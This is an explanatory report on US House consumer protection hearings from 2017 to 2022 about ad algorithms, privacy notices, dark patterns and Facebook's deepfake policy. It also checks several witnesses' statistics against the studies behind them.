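# House Energy and Commerce consumer protection hearings on algorithms, deepfakes and online manipulation, 2017–2022

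## The subcommittee and its hearings

Between November 2017 and June 2022, the consumer protection subcommittee of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee held ten hearings on how online companies treat their users. Members asked how software selects what people see, how websites steer people into purchases and subscriptions, and who should be held responsible for false video. The two most relevant hearings here are one on algorithms on 29 November 2017 and "Americans at Risk: Manipulation and Deception in the Digital Age" on 8 January 2020. The last of the ten was five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the transcripts record what Congress heard about algorithms when the word still meant news feeds, search results and targeted advertising, before chatbots became the main subject. Witnesses also made many unqualified factual claims, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

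### The terms

Greg Walden, the Oregon Republican who chaired the full committee in 2017, defined algorithms as "a sequence of instructions to solve a problem or complete a task" in the official record of that year's hearing, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Algorithms* (2018). That definition is broad enough to cover a recipe, but the hearings mostly concerned software that selects, ranks or targets what a person sees online. Engineers often build such software with machine learning, which the Democratic staff's briefing memo, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on "Algorithms"* (2017), described as algorithms that update themselves using data collected from users. A platform, in the same vocabulary, is a service such as Facebook or YouTube that carries and ranks what its users and advertisers post. The memo distinguished curation (choosing what to show, and in what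 order) from moderation (policing posts that break the rules). The distinction matters because people rather than software made most moderation decisions at the time, as Kate Klonick of Yale Law School told members.

A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired the full committee by 2020, gave examples in *Pallone Remarks at Hearing on Online Manipulation & Deception* (2020). Hobbyists had put the actor Nicolas Cage into films he was never in, and the director Jordan Peele had made Barack Obama appear to insult Donald Trump. Pallone added that the most common use was pornography that showed people without their consent. Cheapfakes are made with ordinary editing, such as slowing a video or cutting away its context, and need no machine learning. Joan Donovan, who led a Harvard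 research team on online manipulation, argued that cheapfakes were the wider threat. Her examples in *Americans at Risk* (2021), the House Energy and Commerce Committee's record of the 2020 hearing, were a doctored video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi and a clip of Joe Biden cut from genuine footage so that he seemed to endorse a white supremacist talking point.

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, usually to the company's benefit. Pallone described a mailing list whose "stay subscribed" button is bigger and more colorful than the one for leaving, and banner ads with a black spot that looks like a hair on the screen, so that people touch the ad by mistake. Hardly anyone would defend the fake hair, but the big button is close to ordinary salesmanship, and designs like it make a legal definition hard to write. Justin (Gus) Hurwitz, a law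 professor at the University of Nebraska, objected to the term "dark pattern", which he thought was ominous enough to count as a dark pattern itself.

Two statutes come up throughout the hearings. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, from 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Members who wanted to change Section 230 tended to stress this protection. Pallone, in his *Opening Statement* (2019) for an earlier hearing, said Congress also wanted platforms to be able to moderate their sites and protect consumers.

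### How a hearing produces evidence

A House subcommittee can hold hearings, draft and amend bills before sending them to the full committee, and oversee the agencies in its field, but it cannot make law. For this subcommittee, the main agency was the FTC. The first seven hearings in this series explored a subject, and the last three were what the House calls legislative hearings, which take up particular bills.

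The procedure hardly varies from hearing to hearing. The majority party invites most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets at least one. Each witness submits a written statement and then speaks for up to five minutes. Members then have five minutes each for questions. They can send more questions in writing afterwards, and the answers appear at the back of the printed record. In 2017 Robert Latta, the Ohio Republican who was chairing, warned witnesses that members would be coming and going because another subcommittee was meeting at the same time.

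The spoken testimony and the printed record each leave out a lot. Hurwitz's written statement takes up about twenty pages of the House Energy and Commerce Committee record for 2020, but at the hearing he had just begun the fifth of his recommendations when the chair told him to wrap up. Donovan had not answered the written questions sent to her when that record went to print, and neither had Klonick in 2017. Members may also tidy their remarks, which Walden joked might make some of the record "kind of fake reporting". The record prints opening statements both as spoken and as prepared, and the versions differ. Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, the subcommittee's senior Republican in 2020, applauded the Trump administration's light-touch approach to AI in her prepared text but left that line out when she spoke.

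Hearings like these are a tolerably good way to find out what informed people believe, but a poor way to find out whether they are right. A member with five minutes and four or six witnesses cannot go through a study's sample, comparison group and effect size, and no opposing expert cross-examines the witnesses. At the main hearings, Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at Chicago, reported that privacy warnings left people's behavior unchanged in his own research. Tristan Harris, who ran the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of social media design, told members that severe depressive symptoms among teenage girls rose 170 percent after 2010, with the rise of Instagram. Ben-Shahar was describing a test he had run, while Harris was noting that a trend coincided with Instagram's rise. Each claim takes up only a sentence or two in the record, and the format does not require anyone to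 notice this difference in evidence. Members can also ask company witnesses what a policy is, but they have no data with which to check how the company applies it.

In *Lawmakers are talking the talk on Big Tech accountability*, Nathalie Maréchal (2022) judged that the discussion at such hearings kept getting more sophisticated and that both members and witnesses understood the harms, but she doubted whether legislation would follow. Maréchal worked for Ranking Digital Rights, which grades technology companies on their conduct, and had testified before the subcommittee three months earlier.

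### The sequence, 2017–2022

Republicans held the House in 2017 and 2018. Latta chaired the subcommittee, then called Digital Commerce and Consumer Protection, and Jan Schakowsky of Illinois was its senior Democrat. Latta presided over the 2017 hearing, which the subcommittee held jointly with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee's Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. All six witnesses were academics. Ben-Shahar, Klonick, Laura Moy of Georgetown and Frank Pasquale of Maryland came from law schools, Catherine Tucker came from MIT's management school, and Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania was the only computer scientist.

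Democrats won the House in 2018, and in January 2019 Schakowsky became chair of the subcommittee, which was renamed Consumer Protection and Commerce. She led it until the end of 2022. The subcommittee held the January 2020 hearing on its own, with four witnesses: Donovan, Hurwitz, Harris, and Monika Bickert, the Facebook vice president responsible for the company's content rules.

The other eight hearings approached the same companies from different sides. At the one on digital advertising, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Understanding the Digital Advertising Ecosystem* (2019), Latta praised targeting that lets a local greenhouse reach gardeners within ten miles, while Schakowsky cited job ads that companies had aimed at particular age groups, leaving out older workers. Reddit's chief executive and a Google policy head were among the six witnesses on Section 230 whom the Benton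 Institute's *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* lists. During the pandemic the subcommittee moved to video. Mike Doyle of Pennsylvania, by then chair of Communications and Technology, said in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Country in Crisis* (2024) that misinformation on social media was driving much of the country's division. (That hearing took place in June 2020; the printed record carries the date 2024.)

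In March 2021 the chief executives of Facebook, Google and Twitter appeared together, and PBS, in *Congress to press Big Tech CEOs over speech, misinformation*, quoted Pallone telling them that "the time for self-regulation is over". Republicans at the same session complained of bias against conservatives, a charge PBS described as unproven. Later hearings took up specific bills. The Benton Institute's *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021) lists seven for the December 2021 hearing, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Subcommittee on Energy and Commerce Hosts Less than Festive Parade* (2022) lists five for the March 2022 hearing. In June 2022, Schakowsky and the senior Republican, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, put forward a bipartisan privacy bill, which they promoted in the Office of Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Bilirakis Announce Hearing on Bipartisan Data Privacy Legislation*.

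| Date | Hearing | Joint? | Chair | Witnesses or bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2018 | Understanding the Digital Advertising Ecosystem | No | Latta (R) | Four witnesses |
| 16 October 2019 | Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers (Section 230) | Yes | Doyle and Schakowsky (D) | Six witnesses |
| 24 June 2020 | A Country in Crisis (disinformation) | Yes | Doyle and Schakowsky (D) | Four witnesses |
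| 24 September 2020 | Mainstreaming Extremism | No | Schakowsky (D) | Four witnesses |
| 25 March 2021 | Disinformation Nation | Yes | Doyle and Schakowsky (D) | Three chief executives |
| 9 December 2021 | Holding Big Tech Accountable: Legislation to Build a Safer Internet | No | Schakowsky (D) | Seven bills |
| 1 March 2022 | Holding Big Tech Accountable: Legislation to Protect Online Users | No | Schakowsky (D) | Five bills |
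| 14 June 2022 | Protecting America's Consumers | No | Schakowsky (D) | Bipartisan privacy bill |

The consumer protection subcommittee held all its joint hearings with the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. That subcommittee also held its own "Holding Big Tech Accountable" hearing, about Section 230, on 1 December 2021. The hearing is easy to confuse with the consumer protection hearing a week later, and Pallone (2021), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, introduced the two as a pair. In January 2023, with Republicans back in the majority, the consumer protection subcommittee took over data policy from Communications and Technology and became Innovation, Data and Commerce.

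### What each party brought to the two main hearings

In 2017 both parties worried that a few companies control what Americans can see online. Democrats were worried about internet providers and Republicans about the companies that own websites. Two weeks after the hearing, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, was due to vote on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike.

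According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee record, Walden told the hearing that someone other than the internet providers was blocking, promoting and throttling content every day. Blackburn pointed out that the FCC's rules did not apply to social media or search. The committee's Republican staff memo, *Hearing entitled "Algorithms"* (2017), warned that platforms "can effectively censor speech with little oversight", because the First Amendment protects their choices about what to carry.

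Schakowsky agreed that the big platforms' algorithms were "tremendously powerful", and mentioned Russian interference in the 2016 election and ads that can become discriminatory. She spent more than half of her time on the FCC. She said Verizon had once blocked text messages from an abortion rights group and AT&T had limited FaceTime to push customers toward more expensive data plans. Doyle complained that the same Congress holding this hearing on consumers' data had struck down the FCC's broadband privacy rules months earlier. Pallone said those rules required providers to ask before collecting information, get consent before sharing it and take reasonable care of it. Jerry McNerney of California added that no Republican would cosponsor his bill to give the FTC new privacy powers.

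Blackburn and Doyle were both right, she that net neutrality rules could not apply to Facebook's feed, and he that whoever owns the line into a house has power over the customer that a website lacks. But this was an argument about which industry to regulate and through which agency. Very little of it concerned how ranking algorithms behave, the subject the six academics knew about. Pallone came closer to that subject when he said that software built to increase ad clicks ends up shaping the news people see, and that racial bias could result. Yvette Clarke of New York gave a concrete example, a letter that she and other members had sent to Facebook about advertisers who could use its "ethnic affinity" categories to break fair housing law.

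By January 2020 net neutrality had dropped out of the opening statements, and the dispute was over whether to regulate platforms at all. Schakowsky blamed Congress's "laissez faire approach" for letting platforms allow online deception to flourish. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee record, she said that the FTC lacked resources, authority and sometimes the will to act, and that Section 230 had left platforms with too little reason to police themselves. She called Facebook's deepfake policy, then about a day old, "wholly inadequate".

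Rodgers compared online falsehoods to the sensational ones newspapers sold in the 1890s, and said the papers had reformed to win back readers' trust. She wanted innovation, including AI that detects fakes, and "not more regulations or government mandates". Citing China's use of machine learning against the Uighurs, she asked whether members would rather see America or China lead in the technology. That argument applies to rules that might slow the building of AI systems, but it has little to do with unsubscribe buttons. On those, she argued separately that heavy-handed regulation would make it impossible for online retailers to offer discounts, at the expense of lower- and middle-income families. She offered no evidence for so strong a claim, but Hurwitz shared her underlying worry that a strict definition would catch practices people like.

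The parties disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests. Rodgers was pleased that the FTC had used Section 5 against online fraud, and Walden thought Section 230 needed another look. Walden argued for restraint because hearings often get results faster than government action does. When a member confronted Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 with Facebook ads for illegal opioids, the company removed them the same afternoon. But that is little evidence of how a company handles ads that no member of Congress has raised with its chief executive.

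Pallone ended his statement by asking how common these techniques are and how much they change what people do. Researchers had begun to measure both, and some of those who had run the experiments were among the witnesses.

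## Experiments and measurements presented to members

### A job advertisement that reached more men

In 2017, Catherine Tucker told members about an experiment she had run with Anja Lambrecht of London Business School. They paid Facebook to show an ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and told it to include both men and women. According to the committee record, Tucker said the algorithm showed the ad to 40 percent more men than women, but her written statement gave a range of 20 to 40 percent (Tucker, 2017). *Algorithmic Bias?*, the published paper, gives only "more than 20%" (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019).

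These figures are closer than they look. Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, a difference of 28 percent. But women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than men did, so the gap in the number of people reached was wider, and the paper's averages imply it was roughly 45 percent. Tucker's spoken figure was therefore fair as a count of people, although members did not hear that there was a range or what she was counting.

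The researchers ran the same ad as a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, targeted at all adults. They bid at most 20 cents per click at first, then raised the maximum to as much as 60 cents in 29 mostly wealthy countries where too few people had seen the ad. They call this a field test rather than an experiment because nobody assigned viewers at random. They wanted to observe how Facebook's algorithm chose the audience. The test provides good evidence that a gender-neutral instruction can produce a skewed audience, but much weaker evidence about why.

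Lambrecht and Tucker also repeated the test in the United States on three other platforms, spending no more than $181 on each.

| Platform | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Excess for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 28% |
| Google display ads | 38,000 | 26,817 | 42% |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | 27% |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 515% |

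Women used Facebook at least as much as men did, so a shortage of women could not explain the gap. The number of women who saw the ad was also unrelated to a country's scores on girls' schooling, women's employment or legal equality. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167 percent of the time against 0.131 percent. Tucker attributed the gap to price. Other advertisers, such as shops selling household goods, will pay more to reach women, so an algorithm designed to save advertisers money will show the ad to more men.

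An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose 100 men and 100 women open Facebook, and for each person an automatic auction sells one ad space to the highest bidder at the runner-up's price. The science site bids 2 cents for anyone, and a phone company bids 1.5 cents for anyone. A shoe shop bids 3 cents, but only for 30 of the women. The science site wins all 100 men and the other 70 women, so it reaches 43 percent more men than women, even though nobody in the example has a view about who should become an engineer. The site pays 1.5 cents for each person it reaches, man or woman. That would explain why the average price of a click in the real data was 12 cents for both sexes, since the advertiser would lose the auctions in which women cost more to reach.

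To get direct evidence on price, the researchers collected the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers. These averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. Across age groups, the premium for women only loosely matched the gap in who saw the ad. The premium was about 10 to 12 cents between the ages of 25 and 44, where men saw the ad 34 to 45 percent more often. Between 45 and 54, the estimated premium fell to about 3 cents, but men still saw the ad 37 percent more often.

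The click rates do not rule out another explanation, that Facebook's predictions of who would respond may have caused the skew. Its auction weighs each bid by how likely it predicts the person is to respond. In the example without the shoe shop, if the platform predicted, rightly or wrongly, that women were half as likely as men to click on the science ad, the 2-cent bid would count as only 1 cent for women, lose to the phone company every time, and reach no women. High click rates among the women who saw the real ad are weak evidence against this, because the platform selected them. If it showed the ad only to women it rated as unusually interested, they would click more than the men did even if its predictions were biased against women in general. On Instagram, where men clicked about twice as often as women, Lambrecht and Tucker suspected that the difference in clicks had made the skew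 worse. They call their evidence on competing bids "suggestive rather than conclusive", but Tucker did not tell members this.

### What later audits found

Researchers have since found skewed delivery in ads for jobs, housing and education, and price alone cannot explain it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) names three main causes: competition for particular users, the platform's predictions of relevance, and real differences in how often groups respond. It cites an audit by Ali and colleagues in which more than 80 percent of the people who received Facebook ads for bodybuilding were men. Other researchers found that ads for predatory colleges went more to Black users than to white users, which a general premium on women's attention cannot explain. Tucker's mechanism is probably real, but she presented it as the full explanation for the gap in her ad's delivery, and relevance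 predictions could have produced some of that gap.

Corpus and Koenecke's own audit examined a live campaign rather than an ad made for research. A state agency was using Google Search ads to promote a website with advice and grants for small businesses, and wanted half the audience to be women. Data from April to November 2024 showed a consistent skew toward users Google had labeled male. In early 2025 the researchers split the budget to target users by Google's gender labels without excluding those whose gender Google had not inferred, whom advertisers cannot target directly. This reduced the skew and cost less than finer demographic targeting. The audit relied on Google's guesses about gender, which can be wrong, and was not designed to isolate the cause of the skew.

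After the Department of Housing and Urban Development sued over skewed ads, Meta, Facebook's parent company, built the Variance Reduction System, which shifts the audience for housing, job and credit ads toward the mix of users eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen, Heidemann and colleagues, 2025) compared this system with splitting the budget by group. According to Corpus and Koenecke, splitting gave advertisers more control at a lower cost.

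But Lambrecht and Tucker had already tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, and Facebook rejected the ad because targeting a job ad at one sex breaks its rules on discrimination. Platforms still forbid US advertisers to target job, housing and credit ads by demographic group. The cheaper remedy is therefore available to a public agency promoting a grants website but not to an employer with a job ad like Tucker's.

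### Privacy warnings and pizza

Omri Ben-Shahar studied how people respond when a company tells them how it uses their data. He tested warnings on people who were sharing deeply private information with websites that had, in his words, "nasty data practices". He told members that behavior was "entirely unchanged" however simple, conspicuous and alarming he made the warning. He also described his earlier book reviewing disclosure laws across many markets. He showed a photograph of Apple's terms and conditions, printed in 8-point type as a 30-foot scroll and hung in his law school's atrium. He concluded that mandated disclosure had "never worked in any area".

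A test of privacy warnings cannot support a claim that broad. Ben-Shahar gave no sample size in his spoken testimony, so it is unclear from that testimony whether the study could have detected an effect. Members also offered another reason people ignore these notices. Jan Schakowsky said she clicks "I agree" partly because she cannot finish the transaction otherwise, and Mike Doyle pointed out that most Americans had only one internet provider to choose from. Someone with no alternative gains nothing by reading the terms. Even so, if people do not respond to a short, alarming warning, they seem unlikely to respond to twenty pages of legal text.

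Tucker's pizza study asked MIT undergraduates for their friends' contact information, and many handed it over. Some students who said they cared about privacy refused, but when the researchers offered a slice of cheese pizza, these students became as willing as the rest. In the hearing, Tucker called this "really very personal data" and did not mention that it belonged to the students' friends. The omission matters because a student who trades a friend's phone number for pizza gets the benefit, while most of the harm falls on the friend. In her written statement, Tucker lists harm to other people as one of three tests for whether data is sensitive.

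She also offered two opposite readings of the result there: that people care less about privacy than they tell pollsters, or that consumers may need more protection if even MIT students act so inconsistently. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right, but it does show that surveys are a poor guide to what people will do. That counts against Laura Moy's use of polls at the same hearing to argue for stronger privacy law.

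Tucker told Doris Matsui of California that merely mentioning blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records, made people more willing to give away details such as telephone numbers, even without any guarantee of protection. She compared this to driving faster because you are wearing a seatbelt. She also thought giving people a sense of control worked better than restricting data or asking for consent. In her research on genetic data, rules that focused only on consent made patients less willing to take part in personalized cancer treatment, while some states that gave patients property rights over the data had more success.

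Tucker simplified another finding more heavily in her spoken remarks. She had written that a European privacy directive was associated with a 65 percent fall in the effectiveness of online advertising for the advertisers she studied, but she told members it was a "66 percent drop in efficiency" and invited them to compare the American technology industry with Europe's. Her figure did not measure the effect on European companies, though less effective ads may have held them back. Frank Pasquale replied that members should look at competition as well as regulation.

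### What companies can infer

In *Testimony of Michael Kearns* (2017), Kearns argued that a list of the data a company collects does not reveal what the company can learn from it. He cited work by Lars Backstrom and Jon Kleinberg, who used anonymous data on Facebook connections to identify the romantic partners of more than 55 percent of users. For someone with 200 friends, a random guess would be right 0.5 percent of the time. The method still failed for a large minority of users, so a company could profitably use it to choose ads but should not treat its answer as a fact about any one person.

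He also described how Michal Kosinski and colleagues had predicted traits such as sexual orientation, race and political party from people's digital records. They used singular value decomposition to compress a huge table of raw data into a much smaller set of features that captured most of its patterns. They then trained an ordinary statistical model to predict each trait from those features. The model could make a prediction about someone whose record did not mention the trait. As an everyday example, Kearns told members that he was an academic who used a Mac and drove a Subaru, and that they could probably guess his politics.

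Kearns said that "another study" had concluded that Facebook could identify relationships that its own users did not know about, but his footnote cites a Gizmodo article headed "Facebook Figured Out My Family Secrets". This is weaker evidence than his wording suggested, because a reporter's experience can show that something happened, but not how often it happens or how accurate the system is.

Inference makes consent even harder than Ben-Shahar showed with his scroll. Kearns said that the scientists who build these models may not know, even afterwards, which traits the models have picked up, so a company could write an honest privacy notice that leaves out what matters most. Inference also complicates Tucker's advice to regulate data according to its consequences. She said she could lose a job or insurance because of her genome, but not because of her searches for flowers for her mother.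 Pasquale used Kearns's work to challenge this distinction, because seemingly harmless location data can stand in for race.

### How common dark patterns are, and whether they work

The figures on dark patterns presented at the 2020 hearing came from two studies by researchers who were not on the panel. Hurwitz (2020) cited both in *Written Testimony of Justin (Gus) Hurwitz* and concluded that companies undoubtedly use dark patterns and that these designs may be effective.

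In the first study, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues crawled about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 instances of dark patterns. Since a site can have several, at most one site in six had any. That is much lower than the rhetoric of the hearing might suggest, but the crawl covered only product pages, so it would miss a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. The total also depends on what the researchers chose to count, and the Congressional Research Service's *What Hides in the Shadows* notes that dark patterns have no uniform definition.

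Counting designs does not establish that anyone meant to deceive. A countdown timer is useful if the sale actually ends at midnight, but fraudulent if it restarts for the next visitor. Mathur and colleagues checked for such deception and found it on 183 sites. Hurwitz argued that other apparent tricks are accidents of complicated software, or convenient for most customers, and Dickinson (2026) likewise finds that app development can produce manipulative interfaces unintentionally. Intent matters when deciding whom to punish, but a customer who buys something by mistake pays the same amount whether or not the design was meant to deceive.

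In the second study, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured the effects of manipulative design by offering people a credit monitoring service and randomly varying the screens on which they could accept or refuse it. Hurwitz reported that the manipulative versions made people 228 to 371 percent more likely to buy. Those figures are ratios misread as increases. About 11 percent accepted on the plain screens, 26 percent on the mildly manipulative ones and 42 percent on the aggressive ones. The manipulative screens therefore had 2.3 and 3.7 times the plain screens' acceptance rate, or increases of 128 and 271 percent. These are still very large effects for a change of screen, and because the screens were assigned at random, the design must have caused them.

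Luguri and Strahilevitz ran a second experiment, published with the first in 2021, to find out which techniques increased purchases. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective, while messages urging people to act now had no such effect. Price again made little difference when the screens were manipulative. A crawler can easily count urgent messages, so a tally like the one Hurwitz cited may include many designs that have little effect and miss some of the worst.

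A trial of this kind could help with Cathy McMorris Rodgers's worry that a strict definition would cover practices people like, because it measures how much a design changes people's choices compared with a plain screen. It doesn't measure whether the change is bad for them. Hurwitz gave the example of National Public Radio, which he said also uses a dark pattern when it urges listeners to give $10 every month rather than $120 once a year, knowing that many will never get around to stopping.

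### Telling consumers and letting auditors in

At the 2017 hearing, Ben-Shahar and Tucker argued against transparency and Pasquale made it the center of his testimony, but they meant different things by it. Ben-Shahar meant notices to consumers, while Tucker meant publishing an algorithm's code. She said that anyone who deciphered the code behind her skewed ad would find only "an innocent algorithm trying to save advertisers money". Pasquale, who wrote *The Black Box Society*, wanted journalists, researchers and regulators to be able to find out what companies do with data.

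Pasquale's main example was Facebook's housing ads. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that advertisers could exclude people by race, religion and other traits that federal law protects. Facebook built an automated check, but when ProPublica tried again in November 2017, the system approved the same kinds of ads. Pasquale later noted in *Additional Questions for the Record* that Facebook announced on the day of the hearing that it would temporarily stop advertisers from excluding people by race. He argued that automated checks alone would never be enough and that people, including members of the affected groups, should review such ads.

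ProPublica submitted ads and watched what happened, which required neither Facebook's code nor a better privacy notice. Its test and Tucker's study were both algorithm audits, which feed a system inputs and measure its outputs. Tucker was right that the code alone would not have revealed the skew, since it arose from what other advertisers or users did. That is a reason to test systems while they are running. Ben-Shahar's results do not count against audits. A notice helps only if consumers read it, understand it and have an alternative, whereas an auditor can spend months on one system and produce results a regulator can use without consumers reading anything.

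Kearns proposed something similar, comparing audits to banks' stress tests. A company would have to demonstrate that its algorithm behaves in certain ways, without releasing the source code. When Anna Eshoo of California asked how near this was, he said "I think we are close", because researchers had already discovered many cases of discrimination by running tests from outside. He doubted that human watchdogs could keep up by examining cases one at a time, and wanted engineers to build fairness into the algorithm as well. He said that a model trained only to predict accurately should not be expected to have any other nice properties.

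The comparison with banks is weakest on access, because outside testers depend on what platforms let them see, while a bank cannot withdraw its accounts from its regulator. Lambrecht and Tucker collected their evidence on prices in 2016 from data open to any advertiser, but Facebook later changed its reporting so that nobody could easily collect the same data again. They could not repeat their test on LinkedIn because it did not report results by gender. These examples strengthen Pasquale's case for legal rights of access.

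An auditor also needs a standard to test against. The state agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study wanted its audience to match the state's population, while Meta's system is meant to match the mix of eligible users on its platform, which may be quite different. If one group is more interested in an ad, equal delivery means fewer responses for the same money. Tucker told members that few people would worry if an algorithm showed more toothpaste ads to one sex than the other.

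## What companies and their observers said about deepfakes and manipulation

### Who decides what comes down

An audit can show what a platform does, but members had to rely on people who worked at the company, or had spoken to those who did, to learn how it made decisions. Kate Klonick had spent two years interviewing dozens of current and former platform executives, as well as moderators working abroad. At the 2017 hearing, she described how the people who made most removal decisions worked.

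According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee record, these reviewers usually acted only after another user had flagged a post, and the post stayed up while a screenshot of it waited in a queue. Software compared new uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images and copyrighted material, but it caught very little. Platforms searched for posts to remove in only a few areas, such as terrorist propaganda. Reviewers worked from internal rules that were longer than the published standards and changed more often. Facebook released its internal rules five months after the hearing.

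Interviews like these can show how a procedure works, but not how often reviewers get it wrong. Klonick also discussed only whether a post stays up, not the algorithms that determine how many people see it. Her account of removals was soon out of date. By 2020 Monika Bickert was telling members that Facebook had gone from mostly reacting to reports to mostly finding abuse itself. The company published the share of removed posts that it had found before anyone complained. That share can be high even when much abuse goes unnoticed, because it leaves out posts that neither Facebook nor its users caught. Facebook also estimated how common abuse was by sampling posts, which is a better measure, but outsiders could not check the samples.

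### Facebook's deepfake policy

Facebook announced its policy on 6 January 2020, two days before the hearing. The wording appears in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020). Facebook would remove a video only if it met all of these conditions:

- AI had merged, replaced or superimposed content to make the video look authentic.
- An average person would not notice the editing.
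- The video would probably mislead that person into thinking its subject had said words they never said.

The policy exempted parody, satire and videos edited only to omit or reorder words, as Bickert explained in her written statement, *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2020). It therefore did not cover the video of Nancy Pelosi that several members asked about, in which real footage was slowed so that she seemed drunk. It also did not cover a clip of Joe Biden that Joan Donovan brought up, which was cut from a speech in which he criticized a culture that tolerates violence against women.

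| Video | Made with AI? | Invented words? | Removed under the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi, slowed down | No | No | No |
| Biden, clipped | No | No, though the cut changed their meaning | No |
| AI video of someone doing what they never did | Yes | No | No, unless it broke another rule, such as the ban on nudity |
| AI video of someone saying what they never said | Yes | Yes | Yes, if convincing and not parody |

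Jan Schakowsky objected that the policy would have done nothing about the Pelosi video. She also asked why Facebook should treat invented speech differently from altered images, and Bickert did not give a reason. But Schakowsky was wrong to say that the video had prompted no action, because Facebook had labeled it false. Bickert admitted that Facebook could have sent it to fact-checkers sooner and that the label could have been clearer.

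The standard was vague. Larry Bucshon, an Indiana Republican, asked who the "average person" was, and Bickert replied that Facebook had been discussing that question with more than 50 experts. She agreed when Frank Pallone described the policy as covering videos "intended to mislead", but later told Yvette Clarke that the definition depended more on the effect on viewers than on intent, which is often hard to determine. Her answer to Clarke is closer to the policy's wording.

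Bickert mainly argued that Facebook had other ways to deal with videos the policy missed. It worked with more than 50 fact-checking organizations in over 40 languages. When one of them rated a video false, Facebook showed it to fewer people, refused to run it as an ad and covered it with a warning that viewers had to click through. Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* quotes Facebook's announcement, in which the company argued that a deleted video would still circulate elsewhere, whereas a labeled one gave people context.

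That argument is reasonable if the label arrives in time. But users shared hundreds of millions of items a week, and even at 100 million, each fact-checking partner would have had two million to check. Facebook used machine learning to choose what partners should look at first and to find copies of stories they had already debunked. Jerry McNerney asked how long the process took on average, and Bickert said it depended. She also did not agree to his request for an independent audit before the 2020 election. Facebook said that April that 95 percent of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the content. This is encouraging about the warnings, but it does not show how many people had watched a video before its warning appeared.

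Cathy McMorris Rodgers hoped that AI would also detect deepfakes. Facebook was then running a public contest to build deepfake detectors, and in June 2020 it announced that the winning model correctly classified about 65 percent of new videos. A platform could use such a tool to choose videos for human review, but not to delete them automatically.

### Cheapfakes and free speech

Bickert's written statement described deepfakes as "relatively rare". Donovan considered cheapfakes the wider threat and thought platforms were leaving them alone. In *Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD* (2019), she said that platforms had refused to remove the Biden clip because it came from unaltered footage, and that millions had seen it. She told members that where platforms had rules against such material, they enforced them unevenly, so copies of the same misleading clip stayed up.

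She wanted Congress to regulate the spread of posts separately from their content. A false post does most of its damage by reaching millions of people, so she focused on the ways a post spreads beyond its author's own network, such as advertising, fake accounts and purchased engagement. She also suggested that moderators step in when a post suddenly gains, say, 500,000 views.

Donovan hoped that this approach would ease worries about free expression. It probably would for fake accounts, because a platform can ban them without judging what they post. The 500,000-view threshold is less helpful, since it only identifies which clips to review. Moderators still have to decide whether a popular clip is misleading, which is especially hard when the speaker really said every word, as in the Biden clip.

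Rodgers wanted "more speech, not less", and worried about government setting limits on expression. Bucshon did not want companies to decide what was true either. Labels partly meet these objections because they add information and leave the post up. But Facebook also restricted labeled posts by reducing their distribution, and Bucshon asked how an ordinary person in southwest Indiana could challenge that. Bickert said people could appeal directly to the fact-checker. This meant that an outside organization controlled Facebook's penalty, and she did not say how often appeals succeeded.

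Pallone asked Donovan whether researchers had enough data to understand who was behind online deception, and she said no. An effort by Facebook and academics to share data about the 2016 election had collapsed over privacy. Platforms also deleted posts and accounts that researchers needed, and she wanted them to keep a record of what they removed. Her claim about cheapfakes therefore could not have been based on a representative sample of what people saw, although later evidence supports the claim.

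### Harris on depression and YouTube

Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, thought that focusing on individual fakes missed the larger problem. He argued that platforms make money from attention, so their algorithms learn to exploit whatever holds it, including teenagers' need for approval and people's appetite for outrage.

Harris's written statement, *Unregulated Tech Mediation → Inevitable Online Deception → Societal Harm* (2020), also includes the 170 percent rise in depressive symptoms that he cited at the hearing, and gives it for girls aged 13 to 18 between 2010 and 2017. The study in his footnote, by Jean Twenge and colleagues, stops in 2015 and reports a 58 percent rise in the number of girls with high scores for depressive symptoms. The federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that 11.9 percent of girls aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in 2010 and 20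 percent did in 2017. The later figure is 168 percent of the earlier one, which is an increase of 68 percent. Harris may have misread a ratio as an increase, as Gus Hurwitz did in his figures on dark patterns.

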